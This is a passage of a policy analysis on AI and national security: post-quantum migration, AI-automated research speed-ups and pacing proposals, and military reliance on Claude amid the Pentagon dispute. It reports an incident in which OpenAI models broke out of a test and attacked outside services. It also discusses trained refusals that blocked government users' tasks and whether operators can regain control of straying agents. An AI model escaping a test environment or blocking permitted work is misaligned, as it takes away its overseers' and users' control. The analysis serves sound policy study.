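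Those dates were already tighter than a year before. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on cryptographic attacks that set deadlines for the government's most important systems, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), carries out the change at civilian agencies. National security systems follow separate rules, summarised in Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*.

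| Systems | Deadline for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| US high-value and high-impact systems: agreeing on keys | 31 December 2030 |
| The same systems: digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| Remaining US agency systems, and all national security systems | 2035 |

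The two AI companies had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but they have moved the date to within seven months. Because they know what the weaknesses are, this change may be the best public evidence of how serious the findings are. The evidence is weak, though, because a young company with modern software can migrate faster than a ministry, and both companies gain from looking responsible.

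Haste is also risky. Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down, and Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, calls the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. CIRG recommends having more standards to choose from and using hybrids, which combine systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) notes that NIST has already picked one backup, HQC, that does not depend on lattices.

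### How soon is soon enough?

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once a method of breaking the cipher exists. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Cryptographers judge the danger with a test known as Mosca's inequality, after the mathematician Michele Mosca. Data is at risk if

*s + m > b*

where *s* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *m* is the number of years needed to migrate, and *b* is the number of years until someone can break the old cipher. The last message under the old cipher goes out *m* years from now and must stay secret for another *s* years, so the cipher has to last for the sum of the two.

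Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years and its migration takes 5. A break within 15 years would then expose some of that data. A break in year 12 would expose messages from years 2 to 5, because earlier ones would no longer need protection. A break in year 8 would expose everything sent during the migration, as well as messages from the two years before it.

Finishing the migration in one year would shorten the dangerous period from 15 years to 11, but it would not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Bellovin writes on SMBlog that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. Even after an instant migration, existing recordings of those secrets would be at risk if someone broke the old encryption in the next 75 years. Most people have much less at stake, and Bellovin gives his own shopping history as an example of data he wouldn't mind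 someone reading in 2101.

For signatures, *s* is zero, because a forger gains nothing from breaking a signature scheme after everyone has stopped trusting it. The only danger is that the break comes before the migration ends, which may be why the June order allows an extra year for signatures. But *m* can be very long for equipment that checks its own software updates, because the checking method is sometimes built into the hardware. If a machine has a working life of 20 years and its method can't be changed, migration could take 20 years.

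AI mostly affects *b*. For years, estimates of *b* depended on when somebody would build a large quantum computer, a big engineering project that outsiders can partly follow. A mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers could be discovered at any time, and only its discoverer would know. NIST now wants cryptographers to revise their estimates of how long the older systems will remain adequate.

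### Would slowing the research help?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued in early December that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her to defend testing their models' cryptographic skill. They add that ciphers become trusted by withstanding attacks, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to respond.

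Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It also reported that the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any important finding. On 8 December, Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reported that the agency disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause.

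The strongest evidence for Goldwasser's position is that two companies found weaknesses separately. If two teams can do it within months of each other, a third with a similar model probably can too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. That gap is very short compared with a five-year migration. In the timing test, a pause in American research helps only if it increases *b*, which it cannot do while a foreign laboratory keeps working.

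But her argument does not settle what companies should publish or let customers do. A criminal group without a frontier model may depend on renting one, so refusing such requests could delay that group much more than it would delay a rival state. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards on their models for this reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that the government should decide who sees what in this field.

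Giving the NSA the first look raises a different problem. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have reason to keep a weakness secret while exploiting it. Soghoian proposes that NIST speak for the government and that independent cryptographers be allowed to receive briefings and discuss them.

### A skill without an entry on any list

None of the official lists named mathematics, and the newest American one covers only cyber capabilities. Officials learned of the secret weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. The models were unreleased, so nobody outside the companies could have tested them for the same skill.

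As with software flaws, AI agents benefit from being able to check results easily. The published HAWK attack includes a way to generate new HAWK-256 keys and test the attack on them, which suits the mass search for code-breaking methods imagined in the Los Alamos paper.

In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the importance of such a finding depends on which ciphers it affects, and its nationalization depends on who knows about it. A secret attack on a common cipher gives one state an advantage over others. Publishing the attack shrinks that advantage, because every state can then use it and has reason to switch ciphers. For now, the lattice papers score low on both counts because they are public and no one can use them in an attack.

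Adding "mathematics" to a list of capabilities that matter for national security would cover nearly every frontier model and much harmless work. A narrower entry could cover models that greatly reduce the computation needed to attack widely used ciphers. Testers could measure this by giving a model weakened versions of real ciphers, for which the best attacks are already public, and recording how much less computation its attacks need. Anthropic's July results, which were public, were close to such a test. But if Reuters' sources are right that Anthropic stopped its cryptography work in October, a government that started preparing in July had about three months before the problem reached systems in use.

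## When does automating AI research matter for national security?

Programming and mathematics are also the main skills that go into building AI models. A model that is good at both can help its developer build a more capable one, which may be better at hacking, code-breaking and much else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list automated AI research as a danger to test for, though the American order of June 2026 leaves it out. Faster research affects a state's security only indirectly. It matters if it brings dangerous capabilities before defenders can prepare for them, or if it gives one country a lead that its rivals cannot close.

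### From coding assistant to research workforce

AI researchers think of ways to improve a model, write code to test them, run the tests on clusters of chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. A coding assistant at first helps only with the code. Once it can also launch an experiment, detect and fix a failed run, and report the result, a researcher can hand over the whole test and set twenty more agents to work on other ideas. The researcher then mostly chooses which experiments are worth the computing time, a skill that researchers call taste. If agents also learn to make these choices well, they can run the research programme themselves.

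The automation of AI research has no obvious starting date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement, and thinks AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

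Even partial automation could turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose one country's best developer is four months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. The lead stays at four months while both work at the same speed. If the leader's research then runs 3.6 times as fast and the rival's speed does not change, after six months the lead equals almost 20 months of progress at the old speed. If the rival's own models double its speed, the lead is still nearly 14 months. The rival can recover some of this by reading published research, stealing weights or training on the leader's outputs, but it cannot train on the outputs of a model the leader uses only internally. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, this is the cumulative logic, in which experience builds barriers against latecomers.

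### How much faster could research go?

The answer depends on the work that AI does not speed up. Suppose a share *f* of the work, measured by the time it takes now, runs *s* times faster while the rest takes as long as before. Then

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)*

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. In a 100-day project with *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the 80 days of automated work shrink to 8 and the other 20 days remain. The project takes 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster.

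| Share of work automated (*f*) | Speed-up if *s* = 10 | Speed-up if *s* = 100 | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When agents do 80% of the work (*f* = 0.8), making them 100 times faster instead of 10 raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Increasing their share to 95% (*f* = 0.95) raises it to 6.9, even if they are only 10 times faster.

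Much of the remaining time goes on experiments. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months. If a new generation of models takes a year to develop, including three months for the final run, extra programmers can make the whole process at most four times faster. Agents also compete for the same chips, so a thousand of them may produce ideas faster than the company can test them. They can use less computing power by testing ideas on small models first, but some methods may work only at large scale.

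A different formula allows for more substitution between labour and chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour with the same chips makes progress 3.5 times faster, almost the same as under Amdahl's law with *f* = 0.8. Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling, because more labour can always make up for scarce chips, so a hundred times as much labour gives a speed-up of 12.6, compared with 4.8 under Amdahl's law. Present experience therefore does little to settle which formula would hold for a fully automated laboratory.

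Faster AI research may also create a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better models. If an initial gain of 10 units leads to another of 7, then 4.9 and so on, the total levels off at about 33. If each gain exceeds the last, progress accelerates until it meets some other limit. Davidson now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had assumed. He still thinks a shortage of compute could plausibly limit how much that labour increases total research effort, and that runaway progress is far from inevitable.

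### Has research already sped up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at a leading company. According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Davidson estimates that extra AI labour produced a gain of about a factor of two without compute becoming a bottleneck, and he thinks this rules out the most pessimistic claims about bottlenecks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

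Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the speed-up is below 50 percent. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips account for part of the speed-up. The disagreement affects policy because the more the speed-up depends on chips, the more a limit on research compute would slow it.

AI progress may also have sped up for reasons that have little to do with AI agents. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, a combination of many tests, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year. In a late-2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later, and that each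 company's pace roughly doubled once. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, since they were still poor. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, a year later.

This explanation fits the index well and weakens the case that AI caused Anthropic's speed-up. Agents may still have contributed, because the same slope can have different causes at different companies. Davidson also notes that if AI did not supply the extra labour, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than expected.

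### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI measures pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, as log-perplexity. This is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent.

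On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

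*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the record for METR, covering 13 models tested on the same unseen data from OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the new rate held, a developer whose model had a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's next range in five to six months.

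The factor of seven is so large partly because progress in the earlier period was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model released around then as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up, and the curve should soon flatten.

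Some of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits there is little test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can shift the scores. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the shape of the curve. The measure also misses gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan's figures showed.

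The record is good evidence that OpenAI's models improved unusually fast in 2026, but weak evidence that AI did the research. The loss would fall the same way whether the gains came from agents' ideas, people's ideas or more chips.

### Epoch AI's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested the agents' research skills more directly by giving them tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would, and were judged by the standard that Epoch applies to people. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent.

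Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the next round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poor at judging which results to pursue.

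These are mostly failures of taste, so they suggest that people still have to direct the research. They are weaker evidence of how much time agents save. If every draft halved the time an employee needed, the whole organisation would work twice as fast even if no draft passed by itself. Agents may also do better inside an AI company than at Epoch AI, which studies AI but does not build frontier models. Epoch AI's reports are harder to check automatically than a change to training code, where a program can measure whether the model learns faster. Results on the test are also improving, as Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the October and November rounds.

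### The Institute for Progress's case for concern

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. In August, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined their argument. It found empirical support for the claim that full automation is approaching, but only qualitative arguments for the claims that automation would be dangerous and that pacing would help.

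The evidence on skill came largely from Anthropic. Its models beat people at making AI training faster when both had the same fixed time. On an open problem in AI safety, the models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation of AI research by 2028, while in a simple METR forecast AI would do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But the remaining tasks could take up much more than 1 percent of the time. If the last 1 percent of tasks were large training runs that took up 20 percent of the time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of five rather than a hundred.

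According to IFP, automation could add to danger because risks could arrive sooner and people might oversee less of the work. IFP applies both concerns to three threats.

- **Attack outrunning defence.** Mythos was a large jump in hacking skill. If jumps of that size came every week, or in biology as well, nobody could prepare defences in time.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test and attacked outside services in July. Models that improved faster than the systems monitoring them could do more harm, especially if one with harmful tendencies were in charge of building the next.
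- **Concentration of power.** A company could use far stronger models internally than anyone else could obtain, and gain great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion.

The last of these is a problem for the company's own government as well as for foreign ones. IFP concedes that it is speculative. IFP also accepts that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, that a shortage of data could hold progress back, and that gains in mathematics and code might not carry over to work whose results are hard to check. In August, Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration, but Anthropic's own tests showed some.

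Critics can reasonably object that much of this evidence comes from companies that benefit if their models seem momentous, and that slowing research would delay medicines and economic growth. IFP responds by proposing that any restriction be conditional. The government would first specify which automated research activities could cause severe harm, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would shift its chips and staff towards spreading existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. This answers the objection about lost benefits fairly well, but it leaves the threshold undefined. IFP also raises, but does not answer, the question of how long policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential. The case for preparing now is therefore much stronger than the case for slowing research now.

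IFP also recommends that the United States extend its lead over foreign developers, partly by tightening controls on chips, to gain time to manage the risks. A rival government could easily see this policy as an attempt at dominance.

### Would rivals sabotage a leading project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would act on that fear. They treat superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to speed up all military innovation. It could give a state "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue its adversaries but not escape their nuclear weapons, or a "strategic monopoly", the ability to neutralise those weapons too.

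Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the states that are behind have a motive to stop the leader's AI project whether or not the leader can control its AI. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, the other states are at its mercy. The three think these states also have the means to stop the project, from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. A leader that expects sabotage should hold back from an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them.

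The argument about motive is persuasive, but the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several places. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but automation is a matter of degree, so a rival would have to decide whether research at two or four times the old speed was worth a strike. It would also have to detect the change, and an improved training method may leave no trace outside the building. Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that a project need not be conspicuously large. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

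MAIM also gives an unsure government a reason to strike early, because sabotage works only before a project succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation can follow an attack. A false alarm could then start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Even a successful strike may achieve little, because destroying a data centre leaves intact any copies of the weights held elsewhere and what the researchers have learned. MAIM is most credible against a huge, visible project that depends on a few sites. It offers much less protection against gradual automation inside ordinary companies, which is the form it has taken so far.

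### Anthropic's 14 days

Amodei wants to slow the process before it reaches that point. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that work on its risks needed time to catch up. The sequel of 30 November proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Separately, it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continues.

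A company that waits to use a new model falls behind by less than the length of the wait, because it can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research three times as fast as people alone and the new one would make it four times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 42 days of human work instead of 56. With the new model, it can make up the missing 14 days of work in three and a half days, so the wait sets it back by only that much. These delays add up only if the company waits again with every new model.

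The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the following median estimates, all of them very uncertain, for waits that apply throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
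| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run will start later but with better techniques. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raised the same problem with limits on pretraining in general, since companies could spend the time finding better ways to train.

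Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland sees some value in the experiment because it gives a company practice in a technique that might matter later, but he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead could cover. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

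The closer a rival is, the more a waiting period can harm national security. A two-month delay would use up two-thirds of the 90-day American lead that Reuters' source cited, but less than a third of a seven-month lead, the top of AISI's range for how far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks. If Chinese developers accepted the same wait, the lead need not shrink.

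## What changes when armies and governments rely on AI for their work?

Armies and ministries depend on office work such as summarising reports, translating messages, drafting plans and calculating how much fuel a brigade will need. General-purpose AI models can help with all of these tasks. The official lists of dangerous capabilities leave them out because a summary by itself harms nobody. But once a headquarters relies on a model for its summaries, the model affects what commanders know, and anyone who can stop the model or tamper with its inputs has some power over the headquarters.

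### From convenience to reliance

Reliance begins when people act on a model's output without seeing what went into it. Suppose an intelligence unit receives 1,500 reports a day and a model condenses them into a short briefing. If the model wrongly leaves out one report in 500, the commander misses three a day, and the briefing doesn't show which ones. Someone would have to go back through all 1,500 reports to find them, whereas a linguist can check a doubtful translation against the original sentence.

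The unit's staffing then adjusts to the model. Suppose 20 analysts used to read 15 reports each, or 300 a day, and ten analysts now handle all 1,500 with the model's help. A simple ratio shows how exposed the unit has become:

*share of work that continues in an outage = (staff × output by hand) / current workload*

The ten analysts could read 150 reports by hand, a tenth of the present workload and half of what the unit read before it had the model. They would read fewer if they were out of practice. An adversary who could cause the outage could also choose when it happened.

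Tampering is harder to notice than an outage, and it can happen far from the unit. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. In July 2026, Google briefly offered a tool that generated artificial satellite images. Within a day, fabricated pictures appeared of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. A model that treated such a picture as real would pass the error on to everyone who read its briefing.

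The other example concerns training data. Researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The number of English-language items in the archive from a pro-Kremlin network grew from 37 to roughly 40,000 in a year. The researchers also got an open-weight Llama model to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. A model that can recite an article will not necessarily mislead an analyst who asks an ordinary question. But once a model has learned from such material, its owner cannot remove it by blocking a website, and retraining a large model is expensive.

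### Documented uses in 2025 and 2026

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the firmest account of military use, setting out facts that neither Anthropic nor the government disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

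Anthropic's terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with the model, but they don't establish whether it did. Colonel Arlon Smith told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marine Corps would not use Claude within the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and coordinating weapons.

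Accounts of use in combat are weaker, because they come mostly from the press and often rely on unnamed sources. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military was still using Claude during the war on Iran. Capacity cited a Reuters report that Claude tools had supported operations there, but "supported" could cover both drafting a briefing and choosing a target. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an unnamed official about friction with the company over an incident involving Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. A later court opinion confirms that the two sides argued about Claude's use in an overseas operation, but does not describe what Claude did in it.

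Besides Claude, the department used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for unclassified work in February, according to Axios. But one company's terms mattered a great deal because Claude had been the first model on the department's classified networks and, Fortune reported, the only one authorised there until shortly before the war.

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

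Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. His company was also concerned that AI could let a lawful surveillance programme go much further than lawmakers had expected when they wrote the law.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer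 gave its offices at most 180 days from 6 March to remove Claude.

In a statement that Fortune (2026) published that week, the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability. This argument has some merit, because a commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that might refuse partway through, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Amodei replied that the two limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that thinks its product is unsafe for a purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the purpose is legal.

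### Opposite rulings from two courts

Anthropic sued under two laws and has won under one. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The government had first justified the label by claiming that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. It later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to declare the company essential, kept negotiating after the ban and were discussing work with its newer model, Mythos.

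The last argument is weaker than it looks. A product can be both essential and a risk, because a government worries most about losing a product it needs. But fear of a refusal differs from fear of sabotage, and the case depends heavily on that difference.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). The majority applied a 2018 law on government purchasing, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The judges found support for the label in the dispute about the overseas operation and in the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once. They held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's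 opinions.

The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot switch off Claude Gov or see how the department uses it, but training before delivery can leave a model with refusals that nobody discovers until a user encounters one. There is little evidence of such refusals in military work. The California court examined an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

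The majority's reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic, because developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in its article *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed the company's chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this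 ruling too, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

### How hard was Claude to replace?

The ban was an unplanned test of how much the department relied on one model. Early predictions differed widely. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, expected little disruption and told MeriTalk that he wanted several suppliers. An official who spoke to Axios thought a quick replacement would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. Reuters reported in Air Force Times (2026) that some users were stalling and others planned to return to Claude once the dispute ended. One contractor said that the department's career technology staff hated the move because they had only just made operators comfortable with AI.

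Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. Circlo, retelling the Reuters report, adds that some staff had gone back to analysing large datasets by hand in Excel.

The move went faster than Saunders feared. In mid-June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. On 11 September, nine days after the 180-day limit expired, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the classified work had nearly all been moved. If the department met the October date, the move took about seven months.

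Both sides had reasons to slant their estimates, since the department wanted the ban to look painless and contractors had to redo their work. A count of workflows also doesn't measure quality. Operators who have used one model for months know which of its answers need a second look, and that knowledge loses much of its value when the model changes. At first, staff would be looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Lauren Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that she worried about this early period.

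### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump had meanwhile turned the principle behind the quarrel into general policy. On 5 June he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The new memorandum's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency can meet much of this requirement by running the model on its own computers and controlling the updates. Refusals trained into the model are harder to deal with because, even if a contract forbids them, the agency can find them only by testing.

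Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. This includes companies that work as subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but has to report it to the White House within 30 days. The other main tasks have deadlines:

- **By 3 September 2026:** a revised directive on autonomy in weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for secure computing facilities with a range for testing AI.
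- **By 3 October 2026:** faster purchasing of the best models from several vendors, shared exchanges of data and models, a training curriculum for staff, and standard methods for testing.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from governance first to speed first. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the four pillars to become contract requirements that directly affect suppliers. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum does forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Anthropic's limit was broader because it also covered lawful mass surveillance.

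The requirement to use several vendors protects an agency against the loss of one supplier, and it would have made removing Claude much easier. But the ten analysts in the earlier example would still be unable to handle their workload without some model. The curriculum is meant to teach staff to use AI and understand its limits, but the memorandum does not require them to practise working without it.

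### A survey of 111 practitioners

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people in the field about these changes. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, conducted the survey and sought out people with significant experience in areas such as intelligence, cybersecurity, military planning and diplomacy. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

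Respondents worried most about adversaries misusing AI, which 72 percent placed among the top three threats. Automated disinformation followed at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI each drew 39 percent. Surrendering decisions is close to the reliance problem, and respondents ranked a version of it as the top military risk, in which AI speeds up decisions until commanders can no longer keep up. They saw the best military opportunities in cyber defence and decision support. They said the main obstacles to military use were untrained staff, poorly organised data and slow purchasing, not the technology.

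Respondents had little confidence that operators could regain control of an agent that strayed. When asked whether an operator could detect the problem, step in and restore safe behaviour, 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible.

Respondents also judged a series of proposed red lines, meaning uses that should be off limits:

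| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| A human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command and communications | 89% |
| No autonomous military action | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

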